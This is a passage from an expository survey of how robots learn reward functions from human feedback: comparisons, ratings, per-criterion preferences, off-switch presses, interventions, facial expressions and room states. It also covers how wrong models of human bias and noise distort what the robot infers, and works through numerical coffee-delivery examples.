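Calculating regret is hard, and the people trained to do it reported more trouble concentrating in the second game. They also had less room to improve, because in that game untrained people's answers fit the regret model better than the answers of people trained on total reward fit the total-reward model.

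Answers that fit the model better didn't always produce a better reward function. People trained in the same game to answer by total reward gave answers that led to worse driving than untrained people's answers did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that total reward leaves out. Apart from the on-screen experiment, each condition had only nine or ten participants, and the researchers had taught all of them the correct rewards. The study therefore shows that wording and training can change people's answers, but not that this helps a robot learn values that people have never put into words. The easiest lesson for a robot's designer to apply is to match the question on the screen to the formula in the program, since a question like "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide what it means.

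### Ratings and separate criteria

A comparison also can't express that both options are bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, return to ratings for this reason, but use only their order. People label each trajectory as, for example, "bad", "neutral" or "good". The algorithm takes one trajectory from each category, ranks them by predicted reward and penalises the difference between that ranking and the labels:

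$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \big(\text{predicted rank}_i - \text{rating}_i\big)^2$$

If the ratings of three trajectories are 1, 2 and 0, and the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Training then adjusts the rewards until the order is right. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent numerical scores. This method avoids part of that problem, since nobody has to decide how many points "good" is worth.

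Kharyal and colleagues prove that the method keeps exactly the reward functions that agree with the ratings. The proof assumes that people never put a trajectory in the wrong category, a much stronger assumption than noisy rationality. In their study with human raters and two simulated robot tasks, the method still beat an earlier rating-based one, although participants varied considerably.

Other extensions get more information from each question. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* reviews several from Bıyık's group, including asking people how strongly they prefer an option and whether they would like more or less of some attribute, such as speed. Letting people comment in ordinary language was almost twice as fast as asking for comparisons, partly because they had to watch only one movement at a time. The group also combined ratings with comparisons to learn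 how individual users wanted a lower-body exoskeleton to walk.

### Doing the task and doing it someone's way

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models on large collections of recorded movements. According to Bıyık, adapting a model to a new task then typically takes hundreds of expert demonstrations, usually given by remote control, which is impractical in most homes.

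Developers can also let such a model learn from its own attempts, as the robotics company Physical Intelligence did with its 2025 model π*0.6. According to *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the system learns from whether each attempt succeeded and how long remained until it ended. From these signals, it estimates whether each action was better or worse than expected, and the model learns to produce better-than-expected actions on request. Human interventions can provide another signal. Bıyık notes that some earlier systems gave the robot a negative reward whenever a person stepped in, but this treats every intervention alike and discards what the person was trying to correct.

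A robot can learn little from success and speed about how a particular person wants a task done. Both coffee paths deliver the cup, and the one past the laptop is faster, so a robot that learned only from these signals would take it, even if its owner would rather keep coffee away from the laptop. Similarly, Torne and colleagues found that robots trained to set a table on success alone put the plates in the right places but often dropped them instead of setting them down gently.

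An ordinary comparison can include such concerns, but it merges them into one answer. In another of their tasks, a robot had to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. If it uses its gripper fingers in one clip and drops the toast in the other, people have to weigh hygiene against success before they can answer. Freeform Preference Learning lets them name their own criteria and compare the two attempts on each one. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to each criterion l separately:

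$$P(A \succ B \mid l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A \mid l) - r(B \mid l))}}$$

A single network takes the name of the criterion as input and outputs the reward r, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing. The robot's policy trains on all the robot's recorded attempts and their scores, and people can then ask it for a high score on whichever criteria they choose.

For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and made about five judgements per pair, using 41 different labels. Each judgement took about half as long as an ordinary comparison, because people watched the clips only once for all five. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method on each task. In a simulated task of putting objects into containers, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary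 comparisons, a difference within the margin of error.

The separate scores also let the robot combine qualities it had never seen together. In another simulation, the robot had to put a nut on one of two pegs. The recordings showed fast and slow movements to the left peg but only slow ones to the right. When asked for speed and the right peg, the robot placed the nut there faster than in any of the recordings. The same policy could also switch to the left peg without further training.

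In the weighted sum, this method learns the features φ rather than the weights θ. The robot learns what "careful" looks like, but not how much time a given owner would give up for it. Someone still has to choose the target scores when the robot runs, and Torne and colleagues leave automating that choice to future work.

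## Signals people give without meaning to, 2018–2026

Comparisons take time and attention, and few owners will want to spend long ranking clips of a robot. But people also reveal a lot about what they want while doing other things, such as when they walk round a carpet to keep it clean, grab the controls of a robot car that is about to crash, or wince. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed one way to interpret all such behaviour as evidence about a reward function, whether or not the person meant to teach the robot anything.

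### Choice sets and grounding

On their account, any human act is a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. The robot has to work out this choice set, C, and needs a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory. The mapping is necessary because a reward function scores only trajectories, so it can score a button press only by what the robot does afterwards. The noisily rational model then works as before, with R(ψ(c)) as the reward of option c. If an option could correspond to several trajectories, R(ψ(c)) is their average reward.

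A demonstration is the easiest case. The choice set is every trajectory the person could have shown, and ψ maps each one to itself, so the coffee owner's long trip still raises the belief in "careful" from 0.5 to 0.77 at β = 1.

Switching a robot off is harder to model as feedback. The off-switch game covered only a robot with a single action to take or not, and Jeon and colleagues say earlier research hadn't spelled out how to learn a reward function from someone switching a robot off. They define the person's choice set as pressing the button or doing nothing. Doing nothing maps to the rest of the robot's planned movement, while pressing the button maps to the movement so far, followed by standing still.

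Suppose the robot has covered half a unit of the short path when the owner presses the button. Suppose also that either kind of owner values a delivered cup at 2 points, since otherwise everyone would prefer a robot that stops early.

| | Press: stop after half a unit | Do nothing: finish the short path |
|---|---|---|
| Careful owner | −0.5 | −2 |
| Indifferent owner | −0.5 | +1 |

With β = 1, a careful owner presses the button with probability 0.82 and an indifferent one with probability 0.18, so a press raises the robot's belief that the owner is careful from 0.5 to 0.82. If the owner doesn't press it, the belief falls to 0.18. The robot therefore learns from either choice, provided the owner was watching.

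In the last case, an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot enters a tidy room, finds a spotless carpet across the direct route to its goal, and infers that people have been avoiding the carpet. To put numbers on this, suppose the owner has walked to the kitchen twice since the carpet arrived. The route across the carpet has length 1 and leaves a mark, while the route around it has length 2. A careful owner loses 3 points for each crossing.

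The choice set now consists of the room's possible states, clean or marked. "Clean" maps to the only history that leaves no mark, two trips round the carpet. "Marked" maps to an equal mixture of the three histories with at least one crossing.

| | Clean | Marked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful owner | −4 | −6.67 |
| Indifferent owner | −4 | −2.67 |

The carpet is clean with probability 0.94 if the owner is careful and 0.21 if not, so seeing a clean carpet raises the robot's belief that the owner is careful to 0.82.

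The method Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 is slightly different. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced the room. Here that gives 0.881² for a careful owner and 0.269² for an indifferent one, and so a belief of 0.91 that the owner is careful. Jeon and colleagues first average the rewards of the histories and then compare the room with other possible rooms, so they reach a different conclusion from the same carpet. The 2019 method seems more realistic in this example, because the owner chose a route on each trip and never chose between a clean carpet and a marked one.

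Jeon and colleagues had to alter other methods too. Jain and colleagues had treated a person's improved path much like a demonstration, but Jeon and colleagues compare it with the robot's own path. They map praise to what the robot did and punishment to what the person had expected it to do, which the robot may never observe. The common formula makes the assumptions behind each signal easier to see, but it doesn't show that people behave according to it.

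### What a tidy room can show

Shah and colleagues' algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. For each possible reward function, it calculates how a noisily rational person would have acted since some earlier moment, and how likely those actions were to leave the room as the robot found it.

Shah and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent side effects. A common suggestion is that a robot should disturb as little as possible. They explain its appeal by pointing out that people have already arranged the room to suit themselves, so acting is more likely to spoil it than doing nothing. A robot that infers *why* the room looks as it does can be more selective, leaving alone what people took care to preserve and also learning when it should take some action. The evidence comes from small simulated environments built to show how the idea works, including one with a toy train whose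 missing battery left the robot unsure what the person wanted.

The method's main weakness is that the robot sees only the results of past choices. It has to guess when people made those choices, who made them and what else they could have done. If the carpet arrived this morning and nobody has walked to the kitchen since, a clean carpet is no evidence about the owner, and the robot's belief that the owner is careful should stay at 0.5. Shah and colleagues' formula would make a robot that wrongly assumed ten trips more than 99.99% sure that the owner is careful.

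### When a supervisor takes over

When someone supervising a self-driving car takes over, their timing gives evidence of what driving they find acceptable. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that the supervisor considers some combinations of situation and action "good enough". As long as the car stays among them, the supervisor leaves it alone, even if they would have steered differently. As soon as it strays, they take over, bring it back and return control. They take over deliberately, but they do it to rescue the car and don't have to think about what their timing reveals.

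The car learns a cost Q for each action in each situation, and the timing of a takeover determines how it labels its own driving. Everything up to shortly before the takeover counts as good enough, so its cost should be below some threshold B. The last stretch counts as bad, so its cost should be above B. The penalties for getting this wrong are

$$\max(0,\; Q(s,a) - B) \;\text{ if good enough}, \qquad \max(0,\; B - Q(s,a)) \;\text{ if bad}$$

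An additional penalty applies whenever another action has a lower cost than the one the supervisor took while driving, so the rescue also serves as a demonstration.

Spencer and colleagues tested this on a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn. They labelled the last 15 time steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. A "sample" below is one time step, and lower jerkiness means smoother steering.

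| What the car learned from | Supervisor's samples before it stopped crashing | Jerkiness after training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | Still crashing after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Rescues only | 223 | 0.0217 |
| Rescues and their timing | 311 | 0.0135 |
| (Human driver) | | 0.0114 |

On the real car, the method that used the timing of rescues needed twice as many samples overall as the one that learned only from rescues, and more of the supervisor's driving, but it drove more smoothly. Rescues are mostly sudden swerves, so a car that copies only rescues ends up weaving. In simulation, the method that used timing needed fewer samples than all its rivals, including the rescue-only method. Spencer and colleagues also prove that, under their model's assumptions, a car can learn to stay within the good-enough region from emergency-stop presses alone.

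The simulations also varied how readily the supervisor stepped in. A supervisor that was too strict kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from, and one that was too patient gave it almost no feedback.

All of this depends on people approving of what the robot does whenever they don't intervene. The real car had one expert supervisor, whom the researchers had told to intervene as consistently as possible. Ordinary people are less consistent, and those in the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues let more of a poor robot's failures pass than a good robot's. If such a person trained a car, the standard for "good enough" would rise as the car improved, and the training data would count some of its early mistakes as acceptable.

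### Reading faces

Jeon and colleagues' account is hard to apply to facial expressions such as a wince. People don't choose an expression from a set of options because it will make a robot behave better, so there is no obvious choice set and nothing for ψ to map. Cui and colleagues avoided the problem in their EMPATHIC framework by learning from data what expressions mean. They recorded people watching a task with known rewards, trained a neural network to predict the rewards from their faces, then used it where the rewards were unknown.

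In the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive badly around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told participants that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that a machine would learn from them.

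Before training the network, the six authors tested whether they could do its task themselves. Each watched the recorded faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three types of object by reward. The score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for guessing. Their mean score was 0.21, equivalent to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. One author scored 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one to beat chance after a correction for multiple tests. Another did worse than chance. The faces evidently contained some information about reward, but most of the authors couldn't extract much of it.

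The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on new recordings of the same 17 people. In a live test with ten other people, the taxi earned more than a random driver in nine sessions. In seven, the set of rewards it rated most probable at the end would make it drive optimally. The same network also helped judge a robot arm sorting rubbish for recycling. After the researchers averaged its scores over 14 viewers, its ranking of eight movements correlated with the true ranking (τ = 0.70).

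The network could transfer to the new task because its input included only the face, not the task. For the same reason, it can't identify what someone is reacting to. That hardly mattered when participants sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at, but an owner at home may be grimacing at a phone. A household also doesn't have 14 viewers whose reactions the robot can average.

Cui and colleagues warn that a company could use the same technique to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, and infer their beliefs about sensitive subjects. They add that a network might misread groups who were rare in its training data. Their own participants agreed to be recorded but learned the purpose only in a debriefing afterwards, because people who know that a robot is learning from their faces may start to perform for it. Informed consent therefore conflicts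 with the method, since an owner who knows that the robot treats a frown as an instruction may start to frown deliberately. The same conflict arises when robots learn from people's habits. A robot that infers rules from the state of a home also learns about guests and children, who never agreed to it.

### Browsing and cooking

In two recent studies, the robot can see most of the options people are choosing from. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) uses what people click on while customising a robot. The 25 participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that looked for lost items, by choosing from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. A search page showed up to 100 options at a time, and people tried out those that interested them. Each person did this about 73 times on average, taking around 9 seconds each time,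 compared with 27 seconds to say which of three options was best.

The study assumes that options a person tried have something in common that the ignored ones lack. A neural network places every option in a space where distance d represents difference, and training minimises

$$\max\big(d(A, P) - d(A, N) + m,\; 0\big)$$

Here A and P are two options from the same group (both tried or both ignored), N is from the other group, and m is the margin by which N should be farther away. The result is features φ for use in later questions, not weights.

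The researchers tested these features on 42 new people, who ranked signals in order of preference. When the researchers modeled each person's taste as a simple weighted sum, features trained with the browsing data did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. With a more flexible model of taste, they did best for videos and sounds, but for head movements they only tied with features from an untrained, random network. The method counts everything on the page that a person didn't try as ignored, so the choice set may include options they never scrolled to. People may also produce less of this data over time, since those who already know what a robot can do have less reason to explore.

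Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, looked at someone making a pizza while a robot passes the ingredients. The person might want the cheese on before the sauce, or no more than two ingredients on the worktop at once. The robot treats each thing the person does as a choice from the actions available to them at that moment. It can learn about its own job from theirs because the model gives both the same weights:

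$$R_{\text{pref}} = \theta \cdot \phi_R(s, a_R) + \theta \cdot \phi_H(s, a_H)$$

The features φ_R describe the robot's action, and φ_H describe the person's. The person can also press one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of what the robot does.

In simulations, the final error in the estimated weights averaged 0.15 when the robot used both the buttons and the person's actions, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. Assuming the wrong β for the person's actions made the error significantly larger. With 21 real people, the errors were 0.85, 1.01 and 0.91 respectively, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Candon and colleagues calculated that a robot with the learned weights would have acted against the person's preferences 36% of the time using both sources and 33% using only the person's actions, so the buttons may have added nothing.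 The robot didn't adapt during the sessions, because the researchers did the learning afterwards.

The shared weights are a strong assumption outside the kitchen. An owner who carries coffee past the laptop may trust themselves not to spill it but still not want a robot to carry it there.

### Adding signals together

A robot in a home will receive several of these signals, and Jeon and colleagues' account gives a simple rule for combining them. Each signal keeps its own choice set, grounding function and β, and the robot multiplies the probabilities:

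$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta_i R(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c \in C_i} e^{\beta_i R(\psi_i(c))}}$$

If the coffee owner takes the long path one day and switches the robot off on the short path the next, the two beliefs of 0.77 and 0.82 combine to give 0.94.

Multiplying the likelihoods of different signals is correct only if the signals are independent once the reward is known. They aren't independent if the person can choose which kind of signal to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged its arm has decided that no nudge would be good enough. In a simulated grid with lava, Jeon and colleagues found that a robot learned more when it took this decision into account. But if the simulated person had picked the type of signal at random, treating the choice as informative seriously distorted the robot's beliefs. The researchers recommend ignoring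 the choice for people who seem to choose their signals poorly.

Exact calculation is too slow for large problems. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use *variational inference*, which replaces the exact belief with a simpler one and adjusts it until it fits. A neural network outputs an average reward and an uncertainty for each state and action, and training maximises

$$E_{R \sim q}\Big[\sum_{m} \log P(D_m \mid R)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

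D_m is all the feedback of type m, q is the approximate belief and p is the prior. The first term favours rewards that make every type of feedback likely, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the belief close to the prior. Another term, omitted here, keeps the rewards consistent with a separate estimate of long-run value.

The method handles comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Its model of stopping is a softer version of Spencer and colleagues' threshold. The chance that a person stops the robot at step τ rises with its accumulated mistakes, and older mistakes count for less:

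$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\kappa \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t}\, \Delta_t\Big)$$

Δ_t is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one available, κ is how strict the person is, and ρ is how slowly they forget. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the chance of a stop is 63% after one action that is 1 point worse than the best available, and 78% if a second such action comes right after it.

Because each signal has its own probability model, nobody has to set explicitly how many comparisons one demonstration is worth. The noise settings determine this implicitly, since the robot gives more weight to signals modeled as more reliable.

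Baur and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, where programs supplied all the feedback. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means roughly optimal behaviour. On a small grid called grid_cliff, single types of feedback scored between 41 and 84, and all four types together scored 100. On a simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 116, higher than the 94 for all four types together.

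The combination had an unfair advantage in that test because it received four sets of feedback instead of one. The researchers therefore fixed the total at 64 pieces of feedback (256 for the moon landing) and searched for the best way to divide it among the types. On the three control tasks, which included the moon landing, combinations matched or beat the best single type. On the three grids, using one informative type often worked better than dividing the feedback among several. On grid_cliff, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99, while all four types scored 62, about the same as ratings alone. The search over all four could in principle have nearly matched the winning pair by giving the other two types almost nothing, so some of that gap probably comes from the search rather than the feedback.

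They also tested what happens when the robot is wrong about noise. In each test, the simulated person was much noisier than the robot assumed or, in the case of stops, much slower to intervene. These are the scores on grid_cliff:

| Signal the robot was wrong about | That signal alone: right setting | Wrong setting | All four signals: right setting | Wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 47 | 100 | 90 |
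| Demonstrations | 80 | 15 | 100 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| All four | | | 100 | 43 |

Extra signals made up for the mistake when the robot misjudged comparisons, ratings or stops, but not when it misjudged demonstrations. In this setting the robot received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so one misjudged demonstration outweighed several hundred pieces of sound feedback. This was probably because the robot treated every step of the demonstration as a near-perfect expert's choice, when the simulated person was moving almost at random.

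## When the model of the person is wrong, 2015–2026

In Baur and colleagues' tests, the robot was mostly wrong about how much noise there was in a person's behaviour. People also make the same mistake repeatedly, which isn't noise. Suppose the coffee owner doesn't care about the laptop but takes the long path every day from habit, because a filing cabinet used to block the short one. With β = 1, each trip multiplies the robot's odds of "careful" by 0.881/0.269, or about 3.3. Five trips bring the odds to about 377 to 1, so the robot wrongly assigns a 99.7% probability to "careful".

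Random mistakes would not have this effect. An indifferent owner who really has β = 1 takes the long path on about 27% of trips. The short trips are strong evidence against "careful", so the odds of "careful" typically fall by a factor of 2.7 per trip. More data corrects for random error, but it makes the robot more confident in a conclusion that rests on systematic error.

### Writing the bias into the model

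The obvious remedy is to tell the robot about the mistake. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman began doing this for known biases. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe the work, a program used Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences and biases at the same time. It covered short-sighted planning and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward r that arrives after t days is worth

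$$\frac{r}{1 + kt}$$

The constant k measures impatience. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but a month later some of them take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. With k = 0.2, the $100 is worth 14.3 at first and the $110 is worth 15.3, but a month later they are worth 100 and 91.7. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal, because an extra day always reduces the value by the same proportion. A noisily rational model has to treat one of the two choices as a mistake.

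The same approach works for the coffee owner's habit. Suppose the robot assigns a 10% probability that the owner always takes the long path, whatever they want, and a 90% probability that they are noisily rational with β = 1. In both cases, "careful" and "indifferent" start out equally likely.

| Long trips in a row | Belief in "careful" if the robot ignores habits | Belief if it allows for one |
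|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.85 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.63 |

The second robot's belief eventually falls back towards 0.5. Even a careful owner would make a mistake on about 12% of trips, so 20 perfect trips suggest that the owner is acting out of habit, which gives the robot no evidence about the laptop.

This works only if the engineer thought of the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A robot designed to account only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

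### Why the robot can't infer the bias unaided

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so it is tempting to let the robot work out the planner as well as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that some planner connects any reward function to any behaviour, shows why this fails without further assumptions. They write the planner as a function p that turns a reward function into a policy, π = p(R). The robot sees π and has to recover the pair (p, R). Three pairs fit every possible policy:

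| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the coffee owner |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything they do, and always gets it wrong |

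A preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The simplest pair that explains the behaviour has a planner that gives π when run on the pair's reward function. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the three pairs in the table, so their shortest programs are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's.

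Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation must include such details and separate them from what the people really wanted. People disagree about where to draw that line, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person over time.

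A robot that guesses wrong can lose a lot. Whatever policy it follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could possibly lose. This is easy to see if, for every reward function R, the person might instead have its negative, −R. The policy's shortfall under R plus its shortfall under −R equals the gap between the best and worst results under R, so one of the two must be at least half that gap. In the coffee task, the careful owner's scores range from −4 to −2. A robot that chooses its path by tossing a coin loses an average of 1 point with this owner and 1 point with an owner who has exactly opposite wishes. Any other policy loses more on average with one of them.

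The robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One possible source is how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Her action fits both motives, although their rewards are exactly opposite. Someone who could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell the motives apart. But this would require knowing which processes in Alice's brain represent the cards, so the problem of interpretation would shift from her actions to her brain.

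### Learning how someone plans

Shah and colleagues tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. In all their experiments, they assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. In one version, they also assumed that the robot knew the person's rewards on some tasks. They trained the planner on 7,000 small grid maps with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. In another version, they assumed instead that the person was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

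The "people" were 12 programs: an optimal planner and five biased ones, each with and without random noise. The biased planners included short-sighted and overconfident ones. These are the average results when the robot planned with the rewards it had inferred:

| How the robot modelled the person | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
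| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The version in the last row demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. It was the best at predicting what the programs would do on new maps. For the optimal planner, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. But the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Milli and Dragan had to construct a case in which the better predictor was worse at identifying goals, but here it happened in an ordinary experiment.

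Shah and colleagues were nonetheless disappointed, because a network only approximates planning. When the person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had some known rewards. They concluded that the approximation lost more reward than learning the bias gained. Their full results are more favorable to learning. The exact planner did better on all six programs without noise, but worse on five of the six with noise. On the noisy program with no other bias, it scored 9%, while the learned planner scored 91%. An engineer who doesn't know how noisy a person is might reasonably prefer the learned planner. It would need a lot of data, though, and few owners will give 8,000 demonstrations.

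### How much error a wrong model can cause

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how wants lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Any model a robot uses will therefore be partly wrong, and the important question is how wrong it can be before the robot learns the wrong reward.

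Skalse and Abate had first addressed this a year earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They counted the learned reward as correct if it had the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranked all policies in the same order. A robot that assumes optimal behaviour can't tolerate any error in that assumption. A robot that assumes noisily rational behaviour can be wrong about the person and still find the best policies, if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. It ranks all policies correctly if its only mistake is the value of β.

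This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a wrong β left the robot 99% sure of a falsehood after one trip, because the theorem applies to a robot that has unlimited data and can adjust the rewards to fit. Suppose an indifferent owner has a true β of 0.1, and so takes the long path 47.5% of the time, while the robot assumes β = 5. If the robot fixes the penalty for length at 1 per unit, it will settle on a laptop penalty of 0.98 instead of 0. The short path then scores −1.98 and the long one −2, which is the right order. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the robot learned. At another table, where the detour adds only half a unit, the same penalty makes the robot take the detour, which this owner doesn't want.

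Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured the size of the error. Let f be the model that the robot assumes and g the way the person really behaves. The model f is *ε-robust* to g if

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \varepsilon$$

The definition requires that if the robot infers R₁ from a person whose true reward function is R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. It also requires that the error is at most ε when the model is right, that f can explain any behaviour g produces, and that f and g differ. The distance d is 0 when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

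By this standard, three kinds of small error can have large effects.

The first is a small change in behaviour. With β = 1, the owner takes the long path 50.25% of the time if it is better than the short one by 0.01 points, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01 points. The behaviour is almost identical even though the rankings are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee an error below 1 here. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because adding 10 points to both paths makes the numbers large without changing the behaviour. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because an owner whose robot confuses these two cases loses only 0.01 points per trip. The mistake counts as a complete reversal only because the distance ignores scale.

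The second is a wrong discount factor, which can do more harm. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.95 but the robot assumes 0.9, and the owner's behaviour implies that a certain two-step side trip is worth −5 to them. A reward function that takes away 185 points on the first step and gives 200 on the second fits this perfectly:

$$-185 + 0.9 \times 200 = -5 \qquad\qquad -185 + 0.95 \times 200 = +5$$

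With the owner's real discount factor, the same rewards make the trip the best choice. This can happen even when the two discount factors are as close as 0.9 and 0.901, if the amounts are around 10,000 points. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem affects every model whose predictions stay the same when rewards move between steps in this way, in any environment where actions make a difference. These include models of optimal and noisily rational behaviour. An error below 0.5 can't be guaranteed for any of them.

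The third is a wrong belief about what actions do, which leads to the same bound. Suppose a person steers a robot across a slippery floor, where pressing "right" is equally likely to move it straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal move. Both average 1 point per press, so the person behaves identically under either. A robot that believes the floor isn't slippery would value pressing "right" at +1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

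These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. They also allow any reward function unless the engineer restricts the set. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a restriction could remove the bad pairs, provided it doesn't also remove the true reward function. In the side-trip example, if no single step could be worth more than 10 points either way, the wrong discount factor would change the trip's value by at most 0.5, and the robot would still avoid the trip. A robot that learns a few weights within sensible limits is therefore much safer than the theorems suggest, but there is less protection if it learns an unrestricted neural network.

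In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan had reached a more hopeful result, finding conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object to those conditions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Another, *strong log-concavity*, means roughly that the fit gets worse at a guaranteed rate as the weights move away from the best ones, and Hong and colleagues don't say whether to expect this in practice. Skalse and Abate also object that the result measures error by the distance between the numbers in the true and learned rewards. By that measure, doubling every reward is a large error although it changes no decision, and swapping +0.01 for −0.01 is a small one though it can reverse a decision.

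### When mistakes are informative

A robot can learn more from a person's random slips than from perfect behaviour, as with the size of the laptop penalty. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that it can also learn more from systematic mistakes, if it knows what they are.

They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, the illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. At some strength, every kind except one made the person's behaviour more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains and losses.

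In a driving simulation, a robot learned more about what a driver valued when the driver planned less far ahead. The driver could merge between two other cars and had one of four possible reward functions, so the robot needed 2 bits of information to identify the right one. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, which gave the robot less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them and merged otherwise, which gave the robot about 1 bit.

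The benefit disappears if the robot has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues scored each belief by its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. A robot that ignores the habitual coffee owner and stays at 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. One that learns from five trips with the wrong model has a log loss of 5.9. In the simulations too, treating a biased person as noisily rational could leave the robot worse off than if it had learned nothing. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one farther away, and the robot infers that the larger one is hardly worth more to them.

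In many cases, the robot's model worked well enough if it had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. Even a model that confused two forms of short-sightedness worked better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but these experiments tested only programs with a single, known bias, not people.

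### Options the person never had

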